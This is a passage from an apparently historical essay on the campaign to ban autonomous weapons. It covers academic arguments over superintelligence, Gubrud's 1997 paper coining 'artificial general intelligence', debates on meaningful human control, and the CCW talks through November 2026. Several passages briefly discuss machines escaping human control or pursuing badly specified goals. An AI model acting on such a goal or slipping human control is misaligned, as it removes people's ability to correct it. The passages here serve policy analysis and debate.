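Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, answered Hawking in an article called *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. Bishop, who wrote as an AI expert on ICRAC, said Hawking was wrong because computers would never reproduce every human mental ability, but also right because even limited machines might threaten humanity's future. In 1997 Bishop had already disagreed with Kevin Warwick, his former head at the University of Reading, who predicted that robots with the brain power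 of insects would lead to ones with the brain power of cats, and then to machines that would subjugate people.

Bishop gave three arguments against machine minds and set them out more fully in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. One is the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines following a computer program's instructions by hand to answer questions in Chinese, manipulating symbols that mean nothing to him. His answers are perfect, yet he understands no Chinese, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. But because Searle grants that the answers are perfect, his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do without understanding, including planning and winning a war.

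Bishop devised another argument himself, which he calls Dancing with Pixies:

1. Suppose that a robot is conscious because its computer runs the right program.
2. Over a limited time and with one particular set of inputs, running the program just means passing through a certain series of states.
3. A rock also passes through a series of physical states. Somebody could draw up a table that pairs each of them with one of the computer's states.
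4. By that table the rock has gone through the same computation, so it must have the same experiences, and so must a cup of tea.

Bishop finds this conclusion absurd and therefore rejects step 1. Critics usually object to step 4, because a different input would have changed what the computer did but not what the rock did. If running a program requires being able to respond to other inputs, the rock isn't running it. Bishop lists the philosopher David Chalmers and several others among the argument's critics. The LessWrong reader with the clock was relying on a closely related argument. Even if Bishop's argument succeeds, it concerns only consciousness, and Hawking had not claimed that the machines would be conscious.

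The third argument comes from Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that for any consistent formal system *F* that can express basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence *G* that *F* cannot prove. Penrose holds that a human mathematician can see that *G* is true. Since this applies to any *F*, he concludes that no program could have the mathematician's insight. But the mathematician can see only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent, which is very hard when *F* is supposed to describe everything the mathematician can work out.

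Bishop concluded from these arguments that there would always be a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the same AI alone, and that machines would therefore never make people redundant. He also thought that a computer could not form goals of its own and would have no reason to subjugate anyone unless an engineer programmed it to. The gap has already closed in some narrow fields, such as chess, where the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

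### Artificial stupidity

Bishop is more persuasive about weapons, where his best evidence is an experiment rather than a thought experiment. He cites Szegedy and his colleagues, who changed pictures too slightly for people to notice and found that an image-recognition network then misclassified them. The same changes often caused errors in another network trained on different pictures. Bishop took this as a sign that the networks did not understand what was in the pictures. A weapon with that weakness could attack the wrong target even after passing every ordinary test, and an enemy might cause the mistake on purpose.

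He also feared what happens when simple programs react to one another. In April 2011 two automatic pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of Peter Lawrence's out-of-print biology book *The Making of a Fly* to $23,698,655.93. To take an invented example, if one program always asks 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always asks 25 per cent more, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $20 million in the sixty-first round. Good's intelligence explosion has the same arithmetic, with each machine improving on the last by a constant factor, but the pricing programs do not become more intelligent as the price rises.

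Nobody lost money over the book because somebody would still have had to decide to buy it, whereas autonomous weapons can fire without anyone deciding that they should. Bishop's military example is the border between the two Koreas, where South Korea installed robots with machine guns in 2010. He imagined that North Korea might do the same, and that a minor incursion might then escalate into a nuclear confrontation. According to the newspaper report he quotes, soldiers in a nearby command centre operated the South Korean robots remotely. The danger he describes would therefore arise only if both sides later let their robots fire without human operators.

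Bishop concluded that AI may be an existential threat to humanity even if it never becomes more intelligent than people. He agreed with the superintelligence writers about the scale of the danger but not about how it would arise. Sharkey later wrote in similar terms in the Scientific American article *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. He compared autonomous weapons to the dawn of the atomic age and warned of wars that people can barely imagine today, but he did not say that the weapons would have to be clever.

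### Too dumb, not too smart

Other British researchers made the same case without speaking for ICRAC. Four months before Hawking's interview, the roboticist Alan Winfield argued in the *Guardian* that the doomsayers who expected ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity were wrong (Winfield 2014, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*).

The AI researcher Alan Bundy, of the University of Edinburgh, argued in a reply to Hawking written in 2016 that any threat comes from machines that are "too dumb" (*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy 2017). He mentioned no connection with the campaign, and it is not clear that Winfield belonged to it either. Their agreement with Sharkey and Bishop suggests that the campaigners adopted a view common in their profession rather than inventing one to suit their cause.

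Unlike Bishop, Bundy thought that science could explain all of human thought and that people could then, at least in principle, reproduce it in a machine. But he objected to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like IQ, on which machines are moving past animals towards people. He followed the philosopher Aaron Sloman in thinking that there are many kinds of intelligence and that AI advances in many directions. A robot car that won a race in 2007 could not play chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces, and AlphaGo, which had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, also needed a person to place its stones on the board.

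Bundy thought the danger was that people would not notice how narrow such programs were. Someone who sees a machine beat every human at Go assumes it is clever in other ways, and then trusts it with a disease it was not built to handle. He wanted AI systems to have a model of their own limits and to warn users when a task fell outside those limits.

Bundy says that dumb machines threaten individuals but not humanity, then describes an exception. Like Asaro, he had in mind the "Star Wars" programme. He was one of many computer scientists who warned that, with no human to stop it, the system would probably respond to a false alarm and start the nuclear war it was supposed to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had stopped any response. When Bundy and some Edinburgh colleagues met British Ministry of Defence scientists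 working on the programme, the scientists admitted that they agreed.

Bundy belonged to an older campaign, but like Bishop he thought that a stupid machine could destroy civilisation if people gave it the right weapon.

### Minds, goals and abilities

Some of these people's reasons for dismissing superintelligence were philosophical, while others concerned the campaign's reputation or what deserved attention. Some of these reasons have held up better than others.

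The philosophical arguments are as strong or as weak in 2026 as they were in 2014, because they do not depend on what a machine can do. However well it talks, Searle can say that it does not understand, and Bishop can say that it feels nothing. But for the same reason, the arguments do not show that people are safe from a machine that does better than they do at science or war, which could be dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

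The claim about goals was more persuasive. As a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Asaro said in Stanford CIS's *How Scared Should I Be of the Singularity?* that machines "are not good at coming up with their own goals". Sharkey and Bishop made the same point. But the machine that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared did not need to come up with a goal, because its makers had given it one. Bishop said that a robot would subjugate people only if an engineer explicitly programmed it to, which overlooks the possibility that an engineer could do so by accident. Sparrow had described such an accident in his note about an aircraft that calculates that it should massacre prisoners.

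The practical predictions have proved the least accurate. Asaro told the same interviewer that building a computer able to find and solve problems on its own would take "a scientific revolution" like Einstein's replacement of Newton. Arkin disagreed with Sharkey about much else, but he also expected limited machines. "We cannot make them that generally intelligent," he told New Scientist in February 2008, and he thought battlefield robots would be more like dogs, useful for special jobs.

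By 2026 a single AI system can write software, discuss a medical case and help to prove new theorems, and it can work for hours with little supervision. Bundy's picture of separate programs that each do one thing is therefore out of date. His point about many kinds of intelligence is still partly right, because the new systems are uneven and still fail at things people find easy. But a machine far better than people at programming, persuasion and planning could be dangerous even if it was very bad at folding laundry. Arkin's remark about robots on the battlefield may hold for longer, since an armed robot needs a body and has to work where it can't count on access to a large computer.

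Sharkey's warning that people trust machines too readily doesn't depend on how clever the machines are, and it still holds. It may matter more now that machines are right so often.

### The embarrassment of science fiction

The campaigners may have disowned superintelligence because they wanted diplomats to take them seriously. The Register was already making fun of them. None of the campaigners is on record as giving this reason.

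Sharkey's remarks to New Scientist suggest that he, at least, was not just seeking publicity. He said that when newspaper reporters rang and he told them he did not believe robots would take over the world, they thanked him, hung up and never printed what he had said. A professor who only wanted publicity would have given them the answer they wanted. Sharkey also quoted Isaac Asimov's complaint that stories about robots had once all been about a takeover. He said that he loved science fiction but treated it as fiction, and complained that the Pentagon did not.

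Still, a story that sells newspapers may do badly with diplomats at the United Nations. The suspicion could be true of some campaigners even if it is not true of Sharkey. Worry about diplomats' reactions, whether or not it was a motive, was never evidence that superintelligence was impossible. It is also a poor reason for silence in 2026, because governments now discuss superintelligence in public.

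### The charge of distraction

Bundy wrote that worry about "the very remote threat of super-human intelligence" was hiding the real threat from sub-human intelligence. Bishop likewise thought people should concentrate on autonomous weapons rather than "Hollywood visions of robot overlords". Both were claiming that superintelligence is far off and that worrying about it leaves people less worried about anything else.

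In 2016 most AI researchers would probably have agreed that superintelligence was far off. Bundy had lived through several waves of exaggerated promises and saw no reason to expect more from the latest. That was a sensible inference from the record, but the latest wave was different. The danger is no longer clearly remote, though nobody knows how near it is.

There was already evidence against the claim about attention when Bundy wrote. Hawking, whose warning had provoked these replies, signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as did Elon Musk and some 1,500 researchers, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. At least in this case, a man who feared superintelligence drew attention to the weapons.

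The charge could be true of governments even if it was false of Hawking, since a minister with one hour for AI may still spend it on the wrong problem. But the argument is about what to do first. It gives no reason to think that a superintelligent machine would be safe, and someone who feared both dangers could accept it.

### The exception: Mark Gubrud

Mark Gubrud signed the statement and drafted the principle that the majority adopted in Berlin in 2010. He had taken superhuman machines seriously since at least 1997. That year, while at the University of Maryland, he wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promoted molecular nanotechnology. The paper contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

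Gubrud used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace people in almost any industrial or military job. He added that they need not be conscious, as long as they could do tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. None of the arguments that Bishop later used against Hawking applies to this definition.

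He also thought a machine equal to a person would in practice surpass one, because it would not get tired, it would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and a factory could make copies that did not need twenty years of schooling. He cited Moravec's estimate that computers would overtake brains, at the same cost, within a few decades, and Vinge's idea that such machines would help improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion.

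Most of the paper is about war between states. Its central example is the assembler, a microscopic machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Gubrud suggested that a mature assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. If so, a country that started to build weapons one hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, and the rival would have 16 times as many. Neither could safely wait, and once their forces were mixed at sea and in space, whichever struck first would have a great advantage.

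No one has built assemblers of this kind, but Gubrud argued that advanced AI alone could produce much the same danger. People limit an arms race because they go home to rest, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A government with a fully automatic war industry could order it into action "without delay or resistance".

Near the end he discussed the singularity. He reported the view that machines would inevitably escape human control, and found it frightening to imagine technology surpassing human intelligence and will. But he was more frightened by "a technology committed to warfare and divided against itself", because people might die in the crossfire. He proposed a ban on weapons in space, nuclear disarmament, inspections and eventually a common system of international security. He did not discuss how to give a machine the right goals.

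The phrase "artificial general intelligence" spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalled that the researcher Shane Legg suggested it in about 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a title for a book on powerful AI. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later. The two men lived near each other but did not meet until Gubrud attended a conference on the subject, in 2010 by Goertzel's account. If Goertzel's memory is right, Gubrud and Legg coined the term independently, making it an example of what Merton called a multiple.

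Gubrud came to the issue of autonomous weapons differently from the four founders. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he wrote that he had wanted a ban for almost three decades, and that he was inspired by an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, not by *The Terminator*. Arkin had used the same disaster to argue for robots. Gubrud blamed human error, but also the crew's heavy reliance on a complex automatic system when they had very little time.

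He was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, where someone asked him for ideas on controlling the military uses of nanotechnology. One of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding to kill. When he mentioned it, people mostly stared, and military people angrily denied that anyone would consider letting machines make that decision. In 2004 he and Altmann wrote an article calling for a prohibition on autonomous "killer robots", five years before Altmann helped found ICRAC.

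The campaigners therefore did not all reject superintelligence. Sharkey, Asaro and Bishop rejected it openly, Sparrow borrowed the forecasts for an argument without believing that machines would ever be persons, and Gubrud thought general machine intelligence likely enough to plan for. The claim of independence also needs qualifying, because the man who wrote the first version of the Berlin principle had read Vinge and Moravec, and their ideas could have reached Altmann and the committee through him.

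It is more doubtful that the worry itself came by that route. By his own account, Gubrud proposed the ban in the late 1980s, before Vinge's 1993 essay, and for reasons that any Cold War arms-control specialist would have recognised. He gave that account almost thirty years later, and Merton's story of the forgotten handbook shows that such memories can be unreliable. But the 1997 paper supports him, since it is nearly all about the arms race and has only a few paragraphs on the singularity.

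Gubrud (2014) kept both ideas in *Stopping killer robots*, where he complained that people were justifying a robot arms race with the same claims that had driven the Cold War. In the extract published by Robohub as *Stopping killer robots* (2014), he noted that some soldiers already followed orders that machines had produced. He asked how people could remain in control if machines one day acted with superhuman speed "and perhaps even superhuman intelligence".

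## 2012–2026: The campaign for a treaty and for human control

ICRAC reached beyond the universities through Richard Moyes, who had taken part in the campaigns that led states to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. He later became managing partner of Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Altmann and colleagues recall that he approached the committee early on, shared many of its concerns and took them to other campaigning organisations. Human Rights Watch made contact in February 2012. In October it met ICRAC and Article 36 in New York, along with the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, an association of scientists that dates from the nuclear debates of the 1950s. They agreed to form a coalition for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

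In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, written with the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. Sharkey and Sparrow had already made much of its case, Sharkey in his argument about distinction and Sparrow in his about responsibility. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person supervised it so loosely that the supervision made no difference. The US Department of Defense issued its directive within days, too soon for it to have been a reply. The Department required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not ban autonomous weapons.

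The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the British Parliament on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked every state to suspend work on autonomous weapons until there was an international framework for them. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, agreed to discuss the subject.

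Eighty-seven countries came to the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2014. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, pointed out that states had now started the discussion ICRAC's founders had asked for. He debated Arkin in front of the delegates. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban, but none of them was a leading maker of military robots. The Czech Republic and Israel spoke of autonomous weapons as desirable, but no country defended them vigorously.

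### Why the large organisations took it up

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied why human rights and disarmament organisations take up some causes and not others. For *"Lost" Causes* (2014) she used surveys, focus groups and the links between organisations' websites, and followed three emerging campaigns, including the one against autonomous weapons. She concluded that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and that they judge a proposed cause partly on its merits and partly on who proposes it and how it fits with the people, organisations and issues they already know.

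That account helps explain why ICRAC made little headway at first. Disarmament campaigners usually argue from victims, and for autonomous weapons there were none yet to point to. The founders' five points of 2009 mixed these weapons with drones, nuclear arms and space. The founders were also philosophers and scientists whom few campaigners knew. Moyes could vouch for them and present the issue as the next in a series that ran from landmines to cluster munitions. States had also set a precedent for banning a weapon before it had hurt many people when they prohibited blinding lasers in 1995.

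Carpenter's explanation is plausible, though one case can't establish it. Drone strikes were also in the news by 2012, and the machines were improving. If she is right, the size of the later coalition adds little independent support to the original worry, because Human Rights Watch examined the issue after others had raised it, and dozens of organisations then followed Human Rights Watch.

Carpenter also studied how the campaigners dealt with science fiction. *Rethinking the Political/-Science-/Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and her own observation of campaign events. The phrase "killer robots" attracts journalists more than "lethal autonomous weapons systems" does, but it also brings to mind a malicious machine with red eyes. A campaigner who uses it then has to spend part of the interview explaining that the weapon may look like an ordinary drone and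 have no desires.

The founders had felt this too. In 2013 they wrote that it was hard to separate fact from fiction about military robots, and harder still to free one's moral reactions from the influence of films and video games. They published Nicholas Maradin's analysis of US Air Force advertisements that borrowed imagery from the same science-fiction films to make the service's operations look exciting rather than frightening. The campaign had a reason to use the phrase whether or not it feared superintelligence, so its use of the phrase is poor evidence that it did.

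### Meaningful human control

In an April 2013 paper on British policy, Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked what this control consisted of. What a person has to do is easier to discuss than how independent a machine is. A campaign against autonomy has to say how much autonomy is too much, and states could argue about that for years.

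The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude control that is only a formality. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Moyes and the political philosopher Heather Roff started from the premises that a machine using force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. They argued that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result, and must be able to act and intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable afterwards.

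France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all stressed the importance of meaningful human control at the 2014 meeting, which suggests that the phrase was open to different interpretations. The United States preferred "appropriate" human involvement, which could vary with the weapon and in some cases be very small. The campaigners' word, "meaningful", would set a minimum if states agreed on what that minimum was.

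Sharkey tried to supply the minimum. He set out five levels of human supervision in his academic work and took up the subject again in the guidelines that ICRAC published for the Geneva talks in April 2018:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
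4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey accepted level 1, provided the person knows the situation at the time of the attack, can notice if it changes, has time to think about the target and the likely harm, and can call the attack off. He would accept level 2 if the person deliberates just as carefully about each target on the list. He rejected the other three.

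Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is surprising, because a person still has to approve the computer's choice. He relied on psychological research into how people work with automatic systems. When a computer proposes an answer, people tend to accept it and stop looking for evidence against it, which is called automation bias. Quick, intuitive judgement makes this worse, because people suppress doubt and build a story from whatever is in view without asking what is missing. Agreeing is the easiest option at level 3, where the operator doesn't have to compare targets as they at least must at level 2.

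It is less clear whether this justifies ruling out level 3 altogether. The strength of automation bias depends on training, time and how often the computer is wrong. An operator at level 3 with ten minutes, two cameras and a habit of refusing approval might do better than a tired operator at level 2. Sharkey's levels are defined by which decisions the person makes, and the quality of those decisions can vary a great deal within a level.

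### Reasons and people

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted a definition that would explain why control matters. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process in him that responds to reasons and that he has made his own. A driver who would stop if he saw a child in the road controls his driving, but a driver having a seizure doesn't, even if the car happens to go where he intended.

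The two philosophers applied this to a whole system, including the machine, its operators and the institutions around them. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in the surroundings that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him responsible for them.

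The tracking condition concerns what would have happened had the facts been different. The tracing condition responds to the responsibility gap by requiring that an officer who accepts responsibility for a machine also understand it.

#### A strike approved in eight seconds

In a hypothetical case, software searching a drone's video marks a man on a roof and labels the long object on his shoulder a rocket launcher. The operator sees a still picture, the label and a score of 92 per cent. He has eight seconds before the drone loses its shot, and he presses the button to fire.

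Under the American directive, this strike is not an autonomous attack, because a person approved the particular target. A treaty that prohibited only autonomous weapons would not cover it. The strike is at level 3 on Sharkey's scale. If the drone had been set to fire unless the operator objected within eight seconds, it would be at level 4, although the operator would have seen the same screen and had the same amount of time.

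We can test for tracking by supposing that the man was a plumber carrying a length of pipe. If the software can't tell a pipe from a launcher at that distance, and the operator can't find out in eight seconds, the plumber dies too. The system fails the condition because the strike did not depend on the most important fact, whether the man had a launcher. It fails even if he did have one, since the operator was then right by luck.

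Tracing may fail as well. The operator knows the rules of engagement but may not know that the detector does badly at dusk. The engineer knows about that weakness but doesn't know that this unit flies at dusk or that it allows eight seconds. The commander chose the eight seconds but never saw the test results. Each of them has only part of the knowledge, but the condition requires one person who knows enough to understand what the system is likely to do.

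Better training could solve the tracing problem without helping the plumber. Tracking requires a better detector or more time for each target. An operator who spends eight seconds on each target can approve 450 an hour, but only 30 if he spends two minutes. To attack as often with two-minute reviews, an army would need fifteen times as many operators.

Records of past decisions could help an inspector tell real control from a formality. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 68 people in a town, 49 of them civilians. An operator who was really checking would refuse about 49 of the 68. If the log showed that he had approved 67, his presence made almost no difference. A low refusal rate would be less suspicious on a battlefield that civilians had left, so the inspector would also need to know who was there.

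In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was male, and the officers understood that about one in ten of the program's choices was wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, people had almost no control over the targeting even though they approved every target.

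#### What the definition lets through

A machine that fires on its own can also meet the two conditions. For example, a gun that defends a warship at sea shoots at objects approaching at the speed of a missile. If nothing else in those waters moves that fast, the gun responds to the right facts. If the captain who switches it on understands it and can switch it off, the result traces back to him. The captain arguably has more control than the drone operator, even though nobody approves each shot.

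This result is awkward for campaigners who want a person to decide on each attack. It also helps Arkin, since the rules in his governor were meant to make a robot respond to moral reasons, and his requirement that operators accept responsibility in advance was an attempt at tracing. A campaigner who adopts the Delft definition can still object that the detectors aren't good enough or that the operator understands too little. But those objections would weaken as the technology improved, unlike the principle the Berlin majority adopted in 2010 that machines must not decide on the use of force.

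The tracking condition is also the part of the weapons debate closest to AI alignment. Both require that a machine's behaviour depend on what people have reason to want, rather than on a crude substitute for it.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in defence policy, warned against holding autonomous weapons to a standard that ordinary weapons have never met. The crew of a Second World War bomber knew little about who was under the bombs and could do nothing once they had released them. A definition of meaningful control loose enough to include that crew would exclude very little, while a stricter one would rule out much of past warfare, along with some weapons that are more precise than the ones they replaced. A campaigner can reasonably reply that area bombing was wrong, and that a new rule may require more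 than people managed in 1943. But then the rule should apply to all weapons, and states would find it harder to accept.

### A moratorium or a ban

Arkin accepted that nobody should deploy these weapons yet, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) he supported a moratorium of the kind Heyns had proposed, but opposed a ban. He argued that if robots could behave better than soldiers, as he had long hoped, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had treated the use of precision-guided weapons in cities as a moral imperative, and thought that using robots might one day be one too. He would not object to a ban if research showed that robots could not reduce civilian deaths.

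Supporters of a moratorium and supporters of a ban agreed on what should happen at the time, but disagreed on what should happen if the evidence changed. A moratorium includes a condition for ending it, while states would have to amend or leave the treaty to end a ban.

In a 2015 magazine debate, Human Rights Watch replied to Arkin's defense of his position. It conceded that nobody could prove a technical solution impossible, but since nobody could prove one possible either, it invoked the precautionary principle, under which states may act against a serious danger before the science is settled. It also thought that waiting would defeat the purpose, because once some armies had legitimate autonomous weapons, manufacturers would mass-produce them, and they would reach governments and armed groups with no interest in Arkin's rules. It thought that restricting the weapons to certain places or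 missions would fail too, because an army in trouble would be tempted to use them elsewhere.

The argument from precaution is weaker than it looks because, if Arkin is right, a ban would also lead to deaths that his robots would have prevented. The argument from proliferation is better because it can succeed even if he is right about his own robots. As an invented example, careful armies might save 1,000 civilians a year with such robots, while other users would kill 2,000 more with copies that had no rules. A ban would then be worth having if it kept the copies from those other users. The main question is whether a ban could do this, and neither side had much evidence about it.

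Arkin's moratorium has its own practical problem. Heyns wanted states to suspend testing as well as use, but then nobody could learn whether a robot met Arkin's condition, and the moratorium would effectively be a ban. If states allowed testing, armies would develop the weapon during the moratorium. Somebody would also have to measure how often soldiers break the law in comparable fighting, which Arkin's surveys had not done.

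Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on development would have been narrow. It would have stopped research only if the results could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons, or if the stated aim was to build them. Most of the parts, such as a program that recognises vehicles or a drone that navigates by itself, have other uses, so an army could have developed most of an autonomous weapon without breaking the rule.

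By 2025 the campaign was asking for a two-part treaty rather than a single ban, an approach the Red Cross and many governments also favoured (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The second would require people to keep meaningful control over all other autonomous weapons. A munition like the LOCAAS, which hunted tanks, might then be lawful if its user could limit the area and duration of its search enough to know what it was likely to hit. The same munition with software for finding people would be illegal, however accurate it was. This treaty would be closer to Arkin's position than a complete ban, but it would still prohibit the robots he cared most about, which were meant to fight enemy soldiers.

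### Whether existing law is enough

Several governments argue that no new prohibition is needed. They say the rules of distinction and proportionality already apply to every weapon, so a massacre by robots would be a war crime under existing law. Russia's delegate made this case at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He agreed that people should control them, but wanted each state to choose how.

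Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave another reason in Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*. He said Moscow fears that rules for "killer robots" would apply to highly automated systems that armies already have, and wants to settle what the rules cover before anyone sets a date for signing them. This is a fair concern. The Berlin signatories faced the same problem in 2010 and made an exception for automation that was already customary.

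The United States reached a similar conclusion for slightly different reasons. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* reports that an American working paper of 4 November 2026 proposed five more years of expert talks on a non-binding instrument. American officials argued that states could adopt such guidelines faster and update them as the technology changed, while a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. They also claimed, as Arkin had since 2006, that autonomous functions, used properly, can make attacks safer for civilians.

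Existing rules do cover autonomous weapons, and Altmann himself had appealed to them in 2010, but it is unclear how they apply. The rule of proportionality doesn't specify how long a person must look at the screen, or whether he may weigh the expected harm a month before the attack. Austria warned in September that without common rules each country would settle such questions for itself. The American delegate inadvertently supported this argument by listing how existing rules apply to these weapons among the matters on which the experts had not had time to agree. That this was still unsettled after more than ten years of talks makes it hard to maintain that the existing rules are clear enough.

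Human Rights Watch has also argued against the weapons from existing law, citing the Martens Clause. This provision, found in the Geneva Conventions and elsewhere, appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch reported that most audiences react to the idea of killer robots with disgust, and in Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. But Horowitz, in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), found that the opposition depends on context. Americans became much more willing to use such weapons when he told them that this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. Public opposition may therefore be weaker once a war has begun.

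The other dispute is about whether a treaty would work without the major powers. Kozyulin compared it to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which he called a success on paper that changed little in practice. Human Rights Watch answers that a ban stigmatises a weapon, which makes even states outside the treaty reluctant to use it. The landmine treaty was long the best example. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared Russia. A stigma can evidently weaken when governments feel threatened, which is also when they would most want autonomous weapons.

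### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This allowed the experts to draft the contents of an agreement without settling the main dispute, which was whether it should be a treaty.

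The delegations finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. They agreed on a description of the weapon. The previous December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had described it as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. They also agreed that people must exercise judgement and control so that attacks comply with the law. This is less than the campaign wanted, because the purpose of control is to serve the existing rules, and Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

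The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign asked for a mandate to complete the negotiations within a year.

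The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers, such as campaign groups, spoke only at the end, as IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports. No other state supported the demand.

Delegates disagreed about whether the weapons were already in use. Brazil's ambassador said they were, and activists told the Associated Press of a few cases in which drones had attacked targets independently. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous weapons in use. As Sharkey had predicted, outsiders often cannot tell whether a person approved a given attack.

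At about five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the delegates gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign called the decision a "watered-down mandate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

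States that want a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. That would be faster, but the countries that build the weapons would probably stay out. For a similar reason, South Africa has argued against leaving the CCW, although it wants binding rules. If the talks continue as planned, the experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding, as Anews reports, and any party to the convention will again be able to block the decision.

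## 2013–2026: AI-safety researchers take up autonomous weapons

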